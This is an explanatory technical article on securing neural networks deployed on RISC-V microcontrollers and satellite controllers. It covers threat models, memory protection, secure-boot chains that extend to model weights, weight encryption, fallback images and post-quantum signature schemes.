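# Secure boot and trusted execution for machine learning on embedded and space-grade RISC-V processors

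## What has to be protected on a RISC-V processor, and from whom

RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five") is an open standard instruction set architecture, a public definition of the instructions a processor executes and the registers through which software controls it. RISC-V International, a Swiss non-profit association, maintains the definition, and anyone may build chips that follow it without paying royalties. Microcontrollers, vehicles and spacecraft use such chips, and a growing number of them run a trained neural network on the device instead of sending data to a server. A deployed network consists of weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and the code that applies them to an input. Both are stored in memory that other software or a person holding the device may be able to access, and that radiation may strike.

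Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage verifies the signature of the next before running it. The chain starts from the root of trust, the hardware and unchangeable code that every later check assumes to be correct. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the system whose code and data stay isolated from the rest, including the operating system. An isolated program inside it is called an enclave. Vendors use the term TEE loosely. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022) compared designs across several processor families and found no single accepted definition, so it sorted them by what they provide: a launch that an outsider can verify, isolation at run time, protected access to peripherals, and secure storage.

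Some attacks bypass these defences. Fault injection disturbs a chip, for example through its clock or supply voltage, to make it compute wrongly. Side-channel attacks extract secrets from information the chip leaks unintentionally, such as through its timing, power use or electromagnetic emission.

### A modular instruction set and its privilege modes

A chip designer starts from a base such as RV32I, with 32-bit registers, or RV64I, with 64-bit ones, and adds extensions. M adds integer multiplication and division, C adds shorter instruction encodings, and V adds vector arithmetic. Designers may also define their own instructions in extensions whose names begin with X, such as Xpulpnn for neural-network arithmetic. *RISC-V and Machine Learning* (Keshri, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 research contributions, covers 47 distinct cores, from designs that process one bit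 at a time to server processors. User mode and memory protection are both optional, so a buyer learns very little about protection from the words "RISC-V core" on a data sheet.

One table in the survey wrongly lists Zicsr and Smepmp as custom extensions, when both are standard. Zicsr supplies the instructions that read and write control registers, and the privileged architecture requires it. Smepmp tightens physical memory protection (PMP), which uses registers to set which physical addresses code may read, write or execute. Because Smepmp is standard, a buyer can ask any vendor for it by name.

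Keshri and colleagues also argue that openness demands stronger security, because an attacker knows the architecture completely and designers cannot rely on obscurity. This is sound advice, but it overstates the difference from other processors. The open specification describes how instructions behave, while the circuits of a commercial RISC-V core may be as secret as those of any other processor.

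A RISC-V core runs in one of three main modes at any moment. Machine mode has the most privilege and is for firmware, supervisor mode is for an operating system, and user mode is for applications. Only machine mode is mandatory. According to RISC-V International's *Introduction* to the privileged architecture, machine mode alone suits simple embedded systems, machine plus user mode suits "secure embedded systems", and all three together suit Unix-like operating systems. When user-mode code attempts something its mode forbids, the core raises an exception and normally jumps to a handler in a more privileged mode. A chip with only machine mode lacks this boundary, so a bug in the application can compromise the whole machine, except where locked PMP entries give some limited protection.

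Many chips have a debug mode, for an external probe, with even more access than machine mode. If the debug port is left open on a shipped product, an attacker can use it to undo most of the protections the firmware sets up.

The settings that enforce all this are stored in control and status registers (CSRs). RISC-V International's *Control and Status Registers (CSRs)* specifies a 12-bit address for each CSR, which allows 4,096 of them. The address itself encodes the access rules. Bits 11 and 10 show whether the register is read-only (both bits set) or writable, and bits 9 and 8 give the lowest privilege level that can access it. For example, pmpcfg0, the first PMP configuration register, is at address 0x3A0, or 0011 1010 0000 in binary. The leading 00 means it is writable and the following 11 means only machine mode can access it, so a user program that tries to loosen the memory rules gets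 an illegal-instruction exception. The cycle counter's address, 0xC00, begins with 1100 in binary, which makes the counter read-only and accessible from user mode. Any program can therefore time events to the clock cycle, unless machine mode withdraws the permission.

Larger chips add a boundary between isolated domains, each with its own supervisor and user code. In RISC-V International's *Implementing Application Processor TEEs using RISC-V Supervisor Domains* (2025), machine mode acts as a "root domain manager" that switches a core between these domains. A small controller without supervisor mode has only the boundary between machine and user mode, plus any memory rules its firmware sets.

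### Where the network sits in memory

A typical microcontroller has 128 to 512 KB of SRAM, the fast working memory that loses its contents without power, and 512 KB to 4 MB of flash, which keeps them (Ngo, 2026). Ngo's compiler, *te-comp*, turns a trained model into plain C code for Arm chips, but the memory layout carries over to RISC-V. The weights become constant arrays, which the linker places in flash. The activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, go into one fixed block of SRAM called the arena. The compiler works out when each result is first and last used, then lets results that are never in use at the same time share the same bytes. The arena also holds the input and output, so the camera driver writes its picture straight into it and the application reads the output in place.

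This saves a lot of memory; Ngo reports 38 per cent less SRAM than a leading earlier engine. But the bytes that hold the picture at the start of a run may hold activations a few milliseconds later, so a memory rule that lets another task deliver pictures also lets that task read and overwrite activations, unless the firmware changes the rule in between or uses a separate input buffer. Every offset is also fixed at compile time, so someone who obtains one copy of the firmware knows where each layer's data lies on every device that runs it.

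The models are small. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2022) reports results for five on Arm boards, from a wake-word detector of 18.7 KB through an image classifier of 98.5 KB to a person detector of 300.6 KB. The software around a model varies in size. The wake-word detector took 28 KB of flash and 4.1 KB of SRAM when it ran directly on the hardware. With an operating system and a machine-learning framework underneath, it took 99 KB and 11.8 KB, and it ran for about 6 per cent longer. Secure boot has to verify the extra 71 KB of code, and the system has to trust it afterwards.

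A small model can still be valuable. Ngo fitted a language model with 8.3 million parameters into 3.62 MB of flash and 249 KB of SRAM, where it generates about one token, roughly a word fragment, per second.

Some devices keep the network outside the processor's own SRAM. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) describes a system that stores weights, activations and training data in 8 MB of PSRAM, which is denser and slower than SRAM. Where such memory is a separate chip, the weights travel over exposed wires on the circuit board, and Schneider and colleagues treat an attacker who taps those wires as a separate class. The vision system needed about 750 KB for training and about 235 KB for inference, so a product that never trains on the device could often keep everything on the chip and avoid this exposure.

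The last items to protect are the keys, because the protection of everything else depends on them. They are very small and are usually stored in one-time-programmable fuses or a protected region of flash.

### An example controller

The controller below is invented, but its specifications are typical. It is a 32-bit RISC-V chip with machine and user modes, no supervisor mode, and 16 PMP entries (slots for memory rules). It also has a direct memory access (DMA) engine, which copies data between memory and peripherals without going through the processor core.

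| Address range | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0x20000000–0x201FFFFF | 2 MiB | Flash |
| 0x20040000–0x2007FFFF | 256 KiB, inside the flash | Weights |
| 0x80000000–0x8007FFFF | 512 KiB | SRAM |

The network is an image classifier. Its 250,000 weights are 8 bits each and take up 250,000 of the region's 262,144 bytes. The region's size is a power of two and its start address is a multiple of that size, so a single PMP entry can cover it exactly.

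Inference runs in user mode, and so does a communications task that parses messages from outside. The main difficulty with the design is that privilege level alone does not separate the code most exposed to outsiders from the code that handles the model.

### What an attacker gains from each part

Confidentiality concerns who can read an asset, integrity who can change it, and availability whether it works when needed. Assets differ in which of these protections they need.

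| Asset | Usual place | If an outsider reads it | If it changes | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot and run-time code | Flash | Attacker can search it for bugs | Attacker controls whatever the code controls | Device does not start |
| Weights | Flash or external memory | Owner loses the investment; attacker holds an exact copy | Wrong answers, perhaps only for chosen inputs | No inference |
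| Activations | SRAM | Clues about the input and the weights | One wrong answer | Inference stops |
| Inputs | SRAM | Loss of privacy for people in the picture | Network classifies a scene that is not there | Device is blind |
| Outputs | SRAM | Labels from which to train a copy | Unsafe action with an intact model | Machine must act without the classifier |
| Keys | Fuses or protected flash | Attacker can decrypt the model or impersonate the device | Device accepts the attacker's firmware | Device can verify and decrypt nothing |

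Different keys need different protection. The key that verifies firmware signatures is public, so it doesn't need to be secret, but an attacker who can replace it can sign their own firmware and take control of the device. A key that decrypts the model weights must be protected from replacement and also kept secret.

Theft of the weights costs the owner whatever data collection and training cost, and it also helps an attacker find inputs that fool the original model. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect copy is enough for this. An attacker with temporary access to a device feeds 50,000 images into its sensor interface, sees only the output labels, and trains another network on them. The queries take about 28 minutes at the test camera's top rate of 30 frames a second. The copies agreed with the originals on 82 to 84 per cent of inputs. The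 researchers then used the copy to compute small changes to test pictures, at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, these changes reduced the original's accuracy from 85.30 to 38.00 per cent. The best rival method, which queries the target directly and sees its confidence scores, lowered accuracy by 19.70 percentage points.

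The conditions favoured the attacker, who drew the queries from the target's own training set. The method also did worse than existing attacks on full-precision networks, but networks on microcontrollers are nearly always low-precision, so this limitation does little to protect the example controller.

An attacker who can read all 250,000 weights out of flash gets an exact copy of the model without making any queries, so the flash should be protected. Memory protection would not have stopped the attacker in this experiment, however, who never read the model's memory. An enclave would not have helped either, although Keshri and colleagues recommend enclaves against extraction by repeated queries, because it keeps other software from inspecting the model's memory but still answers queries. Their other suggestion, limiting the rate of queries, addresses the problem, at least where the attacker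 cannot feed the sensor interface at the speed of the camera.

Research on defences does not match research on attacks very closely. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 works and found that theft of intellectual property is the subject of about a quarter of the attack papers but half of the defence papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers concern inputs crafted to mislead a model, and the review matched no defence paper to them. Secure boot and isolation do not fill that gap, because they preserve the model as the owner shipped it, including its vulnerability to such inputs.

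Altering a model is usually the more serious threat when its output controls physical movement. If a weight is 3, or 00000011 in binary, flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −125 in the usual signed format. In a network of 250,000 weights, most such changes will alter few answers or none, but a few will alter many. An attacker who can choose the changes may make the model misread one kind of road sign while leaving it accurate on everything else. A classifier that stops working is often less dangerous, since the vehicle can fall back on driving slowly. Wrong answers can also occur without an attacker. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) warns that a network too large for its SRAM can fail silently.

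### Five sources of harm

On the example controller, a remote software attack starts with a malformed message to the communications task. If the parser has a memory bug, the attacker's code now runs in user mode. It cannot write machine-mode CSRs, but without suitable PMP rules it can read the weights at 0x20040000 and overwrite the arena. If it can program the DMA engine, it may be able to use the engine to read memory that the core would block it from reading.

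An untrusted program doesn't have to exploit a bug to run on the processor if someone installed it, as with a supplier's library or a customer's own application. Schneider and colleagues distinguish this unprivileged adversary from one who controls the operating system, and therefore memory and scheduling. On a controller whose operating system runs in machine mode, the second adversary already has full control. Even well-separated programs may leak information through shared hardware. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025) reports results from a benchmark, ported from Intel processors, on three commercial cores, the T-Head C910 and the SiFive U54 and U74. Of the weaknesses the benchmark covers, 65.9 per cent were present in all three cores and 6.8 per cent in none. These cores are larger than the one in the example. A small controller without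 a data cache avoids these cache timing leaks, but it can still have other timing leaks.

An attacker can tamper with an update or the supply chain before the code reaches the device, by swapping the firmware on a download server, altering the model file on a developer's machine, or stealing the signing key. A signature shows who signed the weights but not whether they are good, so a model trained on poisoned data still has a valid signature if the owner signed it unknowingly. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that firmware updates are difficult or impossible for many embedded systems, so repair can also be slow.

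An attacker who holds the device has the widest choice of attacks. The threat model for OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust chip built around a RISC-V core, is in the Open Secura repository. The points of attack it lists include the chip's surface, temperature, power supply, clock and reset lines, debug interfaces, and design documents. It also covers a malicious owner who studies one device to attack others of the same type. An attacker with the device can simply plug in a debug probe and copy the flash, while more difficult attacks include fault injection and recovering model weights from the chip's emissions. TEEs give little protection against such an attacker. Schneider and colleagues noted that no design in their survey defended against invasive attacks, in which they included clock and voltage manipulation, and that most commercial designs left side channels out of scope.

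A radiation particle can flip a stored bit at random, which engineers call a single-event upset. The bit may belong to a weight, an instruction or a PMP register. A flip in a PMP register can change a memory rule without any software having written to it. Error-correcting codes, extra stored bits that let hardware find and repair a flipped one, work well against these accidents. They do not protect against a person who can rewrite the flash, because that person's writes also get correct code bits.

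The table matches these sources to the available mechanisms. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about which software it is running. Masking mixes secret values with random ones so that power measurements reveal less. Lockstep runs the same instructions on two or more cores and compares the results.

| Mechanism | Remote software attack | Co-resident program | Tampered update or supply chain | Attacker holding the device | Radiation |
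|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Partly: rejects altered flash at the next reset | No | Yes for unsigned images, no for a stolen key | Partly: a fault may skip the check | Partly: finds corrupted flash at reset |
| PMP | Yes: confines a hijacked task | Yes | No | No | No |
| TEE with attestation | Yes | Yes, timing aside | Partly: reports what is running | Little | No |
| Access control for DMA and accelerators | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
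| Debug lock and flash encryption | No | No | No | Yes, against simple readout | No |
| Repeated checks and glitch sensors | No | No | No | Yes, against many faults | Partly |
| Constant-time code and masking | Partly | Partly: timing | No | Partly: timing, power and emissions | No |
| Error-correcting codes and lockstep | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |

No defence in the table covers every column, and a microcontroller lacks the resources to run them all. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, a 2024 survey of TinyML security led by Jacob Huckelberry judged that masking, obfuscation and even the encrypted web protocol TLS were too demanding for such devices, but that secure boot and locks on reading out flash were practical. The owner has to choose among the defences based on where the device will operate.

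### The same controller in a vehicle and in a satellite

Both uses already exist, at least as prototypes. Keshri and colleagues describe a miniature car whose RISC-V processor recognised traffic signals in 35 of 50 trials. They also describe ICU4SAT, an instrument control unit that analyses data aboard a satellite.

A vehicle controller spends years within reach of strangers. Owners tune their cars, thieves steal them, and anyone can buy the same part from a scrapyard and work on it for months. Defending against an attacker who holds the device therefore deserves the most money, and a secret extracted from one controller should not give access to the rest of the fleet. If a controller refuses to start because its firmware fails a check, the car is stationary and a mechanic can replace the controller, with some expense and inconvenience.

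Many people handle a satellite before launch, including chip makers, board assemblers, integrators, test laboratories and the launch-site crew, but hardly anyone can touch it afterwards. An implant added or a key copied during that period remains a threat in orbit. Engineering models and flight spares stay on the ground, where an attacker who obtains one can study it directly. Once the satellite is in orbit, the remaining ways in are the radio link and any other software on board, and radiation can corrupt memory throughout the mission.

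On the example controller, a strict secure-boot check of the weights rejects the model for one flipped bit among two million, just as it would for sabotage. That rule is defensible in a car, but in orbit it could mean losing the instrument to a fault that might not have reduced accuracy at all. A satellite operator therefore has to decide before launch what the controller will run when its weights fail the check.

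## Setting up secure boot for the code and the model

A signature check protects a device only if an attacker cannot rewrite the code that performs it. Secure boot therefore starts from code in read-only memory (ROM), whose contents the manufacturer fixes when it makes the chip. On a device that runs a neural network, the chain of checks should extend from this code to the model.

### From the boot ROM to the weights

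Each check combines a hash function with a digital signature. A hash function condenses an input of any length into a short digest, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256. According to Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices*, a hash function is secure if it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen digest, a second input with the same digest as a known input, or any two inputs that share a digest. The last property matters when an outside supplier delivers the model. Without it, the supplier could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest, get the owner's signature on the harmless one, and install the harmful one.

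The owner computes the signature from the digest with a private key, and the device verifies it with the matching public key. An attacker who can rewrite the flash could also replace a key stored there, so the device keeps a record of the trusted key elsewhere, usually in fuses. Some public keys are too large for fuses, so the factory burns in a 32-byte hash of the key instead, and the full key comes with the signature.

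On the example controller, the chain runs as follows:

1. The core leaves reset in machine mode and starts executing the boot ROM.
2. The ROM hashes the public key supplied with the first loader and compares the result with the fuses.
3. The ROM hashes the loader, verifies its signature with that key, and jumps to it.
4. The loader verifies the firmware, including the machine-mode code that will set the PMP rules.
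5. The firmware verifies the inference runtime and the weights before the first inference.

An error in step 3 undermines every later step. In June 2026, the chip maker Espressif disclosed such an error in four of its RISC-V chips, the ESP32-H2, C5, C61 and P4. These chips can verify signatures with ECDSA, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves. According to Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (2026), the ROM does not properly check that the two numbers in an ECDSA signature lie in the valid range, so it may accept an invalid signature. The attacker must be able to write to the external flash, and encrypting the flash makes the flaw harder to exploit. No software update can repair the ROM. Owners of deployed devices can move to the older RSA scheme if a key slot in the fuses is still available, except on the C61, which supports only ECDSA. Buyers should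 therefore ask how many signature schemes a ROM supports and how many keys the fuses can hold. Espressif's *Secure Boot* documentation lists room for three keys on several of its chips.

### OpenTitan's boot stages

OpenTitan publishes its boot sequence in detail. It splits authority between a "silicon creator", which sets up the chip at manufacture, and a "silicon owner", which controls the device afterwards and may sell it on. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* page describes these stages for its Earl Grey chip:

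| Stage | Who controls it | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| ROM | Silicon creator; nobody can change it | Verify ROM_EXT |
| ROM_EXT | Silicon creator, through signed updates | Verify BL0, prepare the device's keys |
| BL0 | Silicon owner | Start the owner's software |
| Kernel | Silicon owner | Run the operating system and applications |

At reset, hardware settings for "enhanced PMP", an earlier name for Smepmp, allow the core to execute code only from the ROM. The ROM code can read and write the flash, but the core cannot execute from the flash until the signature check has passed, so a stray jump into unverified code causes an exception.

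Each image starts with a manifest, a block of data that gives its address range, version, signatures and public keys. The ROM uses the manifest's keys only to look up matching keys in the fuses. The fuses have four slots for ECDSA keys and four for keys from a newer scheme, ML-DSA, and the manufacturer can revoke a slot. Each key also has a type, and a chip in its production state rejects test and development keys, so images signed with a leaked factory test key will not boot on shipped devices.

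The signer can restrict an image to particular devices. As OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* explains, the ROM reads the restricted values, such as the device's identity number, from its own hardware and puts them into the hash:

digest = SHA-256(constraints read from hardware, followed by the rest of the image)

If the owner signs an image for device 1234 and somebody copies it to device 1235, the second device hashes its own number, gets a different digest, and rejects the signature. The boot process therefore needs no separate check of the device number, which a programmer might forget or an attacker might skip.

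OpenTitan's guarantees end when BL0 starts, so an owner who wants the secure boot chain to cover a model has to add code that verifies the model to BL0 or the kernel.

Secure boot prevents unapproved code from running. Measured boot records the digest of each stage but lets it run anyway, so that someone can judge the record later, for example through attestation. OpenTitan does both. Its key manager, a hardware block that hides keys from software, starts with a secret root key and mixes in measurements as the boot proceeds, so different software leads to different attestation keys. For sealing (encrypting data so that only approved software can recover it), the key manager mixes in a value from the signed manifest instead of the ROM_EXT digest. The signer can keep that value constant across updates, so stored data stays readable after a bug fix.

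### Signing the model as an item of its own

The simplest design compiles the weights into the firmware and signs the whole image once. This works well if one company produces both and updates them together, but less well if the model changes monthly and the firmware yearly, or if a supplier owns the model. Signing the model and the firmware separately solves this, but it lets an attacker or a careless technician combine a genuine model with a genuine runtime that was never meant to run it.

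A signed manifest can rule out such combinations. For the example controller it might contain:

| Field | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | SHA-256 of all 262,144 bytes from 0x20040000 | Altered weights |
| Runtime | Digest of the approved inference code | Code that reads the weights differently |
| Input format | 96 × 96 pixels, RGB, 8 bits per channel | Swapped colours or wrong image size |
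| Quantization | Scale and zero point for the input and each layer | Misread numbers |
| Model version | 7 | Return to an older model |
| Device class | Product and hardware revision | Model for a different camera |

The digest covers the 12,144 unused bytes at the end of the region too, so nobody can hide data there.

Quantization stores a network's numbers as small integers. The runtime recovers each real value as scale × (stored value − zero point). Suppose the network's inputs run from −1 to about 1, with a scale of 1/128 and a zero point of 128. A pixel stored as 192 then means (192 − 128) ÷ 128 = 0.5. If the runtime uses a zero point of 0 instead, it reads the same pixel as 1.5, which is outside the range the network was trained on. The network's answers may then be wrong even though every weight is intact and every signature is valid.

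The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has nearly finished a standard format for the general fields. *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines a manifest as metadata about code or data, including where to find it, which devices it applies to, and how cryptography protects it. The IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* page lists that draft and a companion on encrypted payloads as awaiting final publication in mid-2026. A vendor would have to add the runtime, input and quantization fields. Banegas and colleagues measured only 419 bytes of metadata, plus the signature, for a minimal firmware update.

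The version number guards against rollback, where an attacker installs an old release with a valid signature and a known flaw. For a model, the flaw may be a type of road sign that it misreads. The device stores a minimum version and rejects anything lower. The minimum has to be in fuses or protected storage, because an attacker who can rewrite the flash could also reset a minimum stored there. OpenTitan has a dedicated command that raises the minimum version for BL0.

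Raising the minimum allowed version too early can disable the device. If version 7 crashes and the minimum is already 7, the working copy of version 6 will no longer start. The owner should raise the minimum only after version 7 has run reliably and the backup slot also holds a version that meets the new minimum. Each fuse in the counter can change only once, so it makes sense to advance the counter for security fixes but not for routine retraining.

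### How much boot time the weights add

The device has to hash every byte of the weights, which takes:

time = bytes × cycles per byte ÷ clock rate

Wagner, Oberhansl and Schink (2022), in *To Be, or Not to Be Stateful*, timed boot operations on Ibex, the 32-bit RISC-V core in OpenTitan. Their results imply about 200 cycles per byte for SHA-256 in software and about 11 with OpenTitan's hash accelerator. At a clock rate of 100 MHz, the example's 256 KiB region takes:

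- in software, 262,144 × 200 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.52 seconds
- with the accelerator, 262,144 × 11 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.029 seconds

The software was plain Rust, not optimised for RISC-V, so tuned code should be faster. The accelerator could be faster too. It processes a 64-byte block in 65 cycles, about one cycle per byte, so moving data to it probably takes most of the 11 cycles per byte.

Half a second is too long for many products. lowRISC, the non-profit company that looks after OpenTitan, sets a target of 100 milliseconds for all of secure boot in *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) accelerator hardware extensions for post-quantum cryptography*, because PCIe devices must finish within 120. A controller without a hash accelerator can start its essential firmware first and check the model afterwards, as long as it runs no inference until the check passes. Putting the digests of the runtime and the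 model into one signed manifest also saves time, because the device then verifies one signature for both.

### Encrypting the stored weights

Signing the weights does not keep them secret. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for Arm microcontrollers, assumes an attacker who copies unprotected models directly from flash. Encrypting the weights makes such a copy useless without the key, so the strength of the protection depends on where the key comes from.

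The model's encryption key is commonly a random value stored in fuses that only the decryption hardware can read. Each device should have its own key, because someone who extracted a shared key by dismantling one controller could decrypt the model from all of them. Since the flash contents then differ between devices, the update server can send the model encrypted for transport, and each device decrypts it, checks it and encrypts it again under its own key. The manifest's digest should cover the decrypted weights, so that one signature works for every device.

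A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences, such as whether each SRAM cell tends to power up as 0 or 1. The chip does not store the key, so an attacker who opens it while it is off cannot read the key from fuses. But some cells vary between power-ups, so the chip needs error correction and stored helper data to reproduce the key. If ageing, temperature or radiation changes too many cells, the chip loses the key and access to the model. A satellite operator should test for this before launch or keep a second way to recover the weights.

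Encryption alone does not stop tampering. *Tessera* (2026), which describes a design for streaming encrypted weights to accelerators, acknowledges that an attacker who can write to external memory can alter the encrypted data and corrupt the decrypted weights without setting off an alarm. Some encryption modes combine each data bit with a key bit, so flipping a stored bit flips the same bit of the weight. An attacker could turn a weight of 3 into −125 this way without knowing the key. Espressif's flash encryption uses XTS-AES, in which changing one bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block. This gives the attacker less control over the result, but the decryption hardware still raises no error. The weights therefore need both encryption and a signed digest.

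### When the weights can change after the check

The example controller keeps its weights in on-chip flash. After checking them, the firmware can lock that region against writing until the next reset, if the flash controller supports this. Many products instead store the weights on a separate flash chip and reread them for every inference. An attacker with access to the wires between the chips can supply the genuine weights during the boot check and different ones later.

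The most direct remedy is to copy the weights into SRAM, hash the copy and use only that copy. Hashing the flash first and copying afterwards would reopen the gap. On the example controller, the copy would take 256 of the 512 KiB of SRAM, which may leave too little for activations and the rest of the software.

A device with less memory can check the weights in pieces. Dividing 262,144 bytes into 4,096-byte blocks gives 64 blocks, whose SHA-256 digests take 64 × 32 = 2,048 bytes. The signed manifest covers the list of digests, which the firmware keeps in SRAM. Before using a block, the firmware copies it into a buffer, hashes it there and compares the result with the list. An inference that reads every weight once then takes about 29 milliseconds longer with the hash accelerator and half a second longer without it. That is acceptable for a camera that takes a picture every minute, but it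 would rule out 30 frames a second.

Larger models need longer lists. *Tessera* suggests using a Merkle tree for these models as future work. A program builds the tree by hashing neighbouring digests in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one root digest remains. The chip needs to store only the root. For 64 blocks the tree has six levels, so checking a block requires six extra digests from external memory and six more hashes. The 2 KiB list is simpler for the example.

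Simpler measures provide partial protection. Rehashing the whole model every few minutes detects lasting damage, including radiation damage, but an attacker who controls the connections to the flash can supply the genuine weights during each check. Espressif recommends versions of its chips with the flash inside the same package, so that an attacker has to open the package to reach those connections.

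### Choosing a signature scheme that will last

A large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that ECDSA and RSA depend on, so its owner could compute the private key from the public key and sign any firmware. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, a post by the chip-security company zeroRISC, cites a 2023 survey in which experts put the chance of a machine that could break 2,048-bit RSA within a day at 17 to 31 per cent by 2033. Their estimates passed 50 per cent only in 2038. A chip designed now may still be in use then, with the same ROM, so makers of long-lived devices are changing schemes well before they have to.

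In the same post, zeroRISC says that attacks which record data now to decrypt it later are no concern for secure boot. But Espressif's *Hybrid Secure Boot with Post-Quantum Verification on ESP32-Class Targets* (2026) says that an attacker can store signed firmware today and attack it later. zeroRISC's argument is better for signatures, because a future attacker would forge a new image, which requires only the public key, and a collection of old images adds little. Recording does threaten encrypted models. If an update server and a device agree on the transport key using elliptic-curve cryptography, someone who records the download may be able to decrypt the weights years later.

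Three replacements have been standardized. ML-DSA (formerly Dilithium) relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. LMS and SLH-DSA (formerly SPHINCS+) rely only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer.

LMS signs messages using chains of hashes. If one piece of the message digest has the value 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, the signer hashes a secret number twice and publishes the result. The verifier hashes that result once more and checks that it matches the end of the chain, which the public key fixes. A checksum, signed in the same way, prevents an attacker from hashing further along the chains to sign a different message. Signing two messages with the same chains reveals more points on them and may allow forgeries, so each set of chains can safely sign only one message. LMS joins many sets in a Merkle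 tree whose root is the public key. A tree with 15 levels allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 signatures, and Wagner and colleagues calculated that two updates a day for 40 years would need 29,200.

The signer must never lose track of which sets it has used. Restoring a signing server from an old backup could break the scheme. SLH-DSA removes this risk, but its signatures are larger, ranging from 7.8 to 49.8 kB according to *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026).

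The table compares the schemes on RISC-V chips. The figures for LMS, the larger SLH-DSA variant and ECDSA in software come from Wagner and colleagues, converted here to a 100 MHz clock. *Future of PQC on OpenTitan*, also by zeroRISC, gives the accelerated times for ECDSA and the smaller SLH-DSA variant. The ML-DSA times come from Espressif's prototype, which ran at 80 MHz, and from lowRISC's extended coprocessor. *Zirah* (2026), a paper on a signing device, lists the ML-DSA-65 sizes.

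| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Verification in software | With hardware acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 500 ms | 4.2 ms |
| LMS, compact setting | 32 bytes | 1.6 KiB | 301 ms | 5.2 ms |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7.8 kB | – | 9.3 ms |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 bytes | 29 KiB | 700 ms | 33–50 ms |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 68 ms | – |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | – | 3 ms |

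These measurements used different cores and libraries, and the choice of library can matter more than the scheme. Banegas and colleagues verified Ed25519 elliptic-curve signatures on one RISC-V microcontroller in 41 milliseconds with one library and 2,242 milliseconds with another. On the same chip, ECDSA took 308 milliseconds, LMS took 122, and an early, lower-security version of ML-DSA took 17, so the newer schemes are not necessarily slower to verify.

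Post-quantum signatures need more space. The early ML-DSA code used 19.6 kB of working memory and LMS used 1.7 kB, on a chip with 32 kB in total. Espressif's prototype sets aside 72 KB. An ML-DSA-65 key and signature together add only 2 per cent to the size of a 256 KiB model.

LMS suits the example controller best on technical grounds because it is compact, needs little memory and benefits from a hash accelerator. SLH-DSA is the better choice if the owner cannot guarantee careful record-keeping at the signing server. zeroRISC tested a variant of SLH-DSA limited to about a million signatures per key, which is far more than any firmware needs. Its signatures were 58 per cent smaller, and verification took 79 per cent less time.

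Government rules may determine the choice of signature scheme. CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's rules for national-security systems, calls for exclusive use of post-quantum signatures by 2030, according to wolfSSL's *wolfBoot* announcement. lowRISC chose ML-DSA-87 to comply with these rules. In *Q-Safe Secure Boot*, slides from the cryptography company PQShield, Poschmann lists SLH-DSA as barred from US government use and says that France and Germany require post-quantum signatures to be paired with conventional ones. Wagner and colleagues, citing both countries' security agencies, note that hash-based schemes do not need this pairing.

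OpenTitan requires both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature unless the manufacturer turns the second off. *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan* explains that the project adopted the double check with SLH-DSA because the developers worried that new code might contain a bug. Espressif's 2026 flaw shows that the bug can be in the established scheme instead. Full protection also needs the post-quantum check to be in ROM. In Espressif's prototype, the ROM still verifies the loader with ECDSA alone, and the loader checks the ML-DSA signature on the application, so anyone who can forge the ECDSA signature can install a loader that skips the ML-DSA check.

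### What to run when a check fails

OpenTitan does not boot if neither of its two slots holds a valid image, which is reasonable for a security chip. A vehicle controller may need a different response, because it can reset after a dip in supply voltage while the car is moving, and the car would lose a function if the controller refused to start. The owner has to provide a signed fallback in advance, because if the controller ran unverified code instead, an attacker could trigger this by damaging the valid copy.

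Signing the model separately from the firmware lets the controller start when only the weights fail verification. It can leave inference switched off, keep its communications running and report the fault.

Keeping a complete older release in a second slot protects against corrupted flash and interrupted updates. Espressif's *Secure Boot V2* loader tries images in turn until it finds a valid one. *Hybrid Post-Quantum + Classical Secure Boot for SmallSat Avionics* (Lacamera, 2026) describes a more careful version for small satellites in the open-source bootloader wolfBoot. wolfBoot records its progress during an update, so a power cut does no lasting harm. After its first start, the new software must confirm that it works, or wolfBoot returns to the previous release.

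A classifier can start and run without crashing and still give wrong labels, so the firmware should classify a few stored pictures with known answers before it confirms the update. On the example controller, keeping a second copy of the weights to fall back on uses 256 KiB, an eighth of the flash. The fallback will not help if both releases share a flaw, or if the owner has revoked the key that signed them.

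A minimal fallback is a small signed program that does little more than communicate and accept new software. It changes rarely and is small enough to store in several places. It is most useful in orbit, because a satellite that can still receive commands can usually be repaired. It is less useful in a car, where it could not take over functions such as lane keeping.

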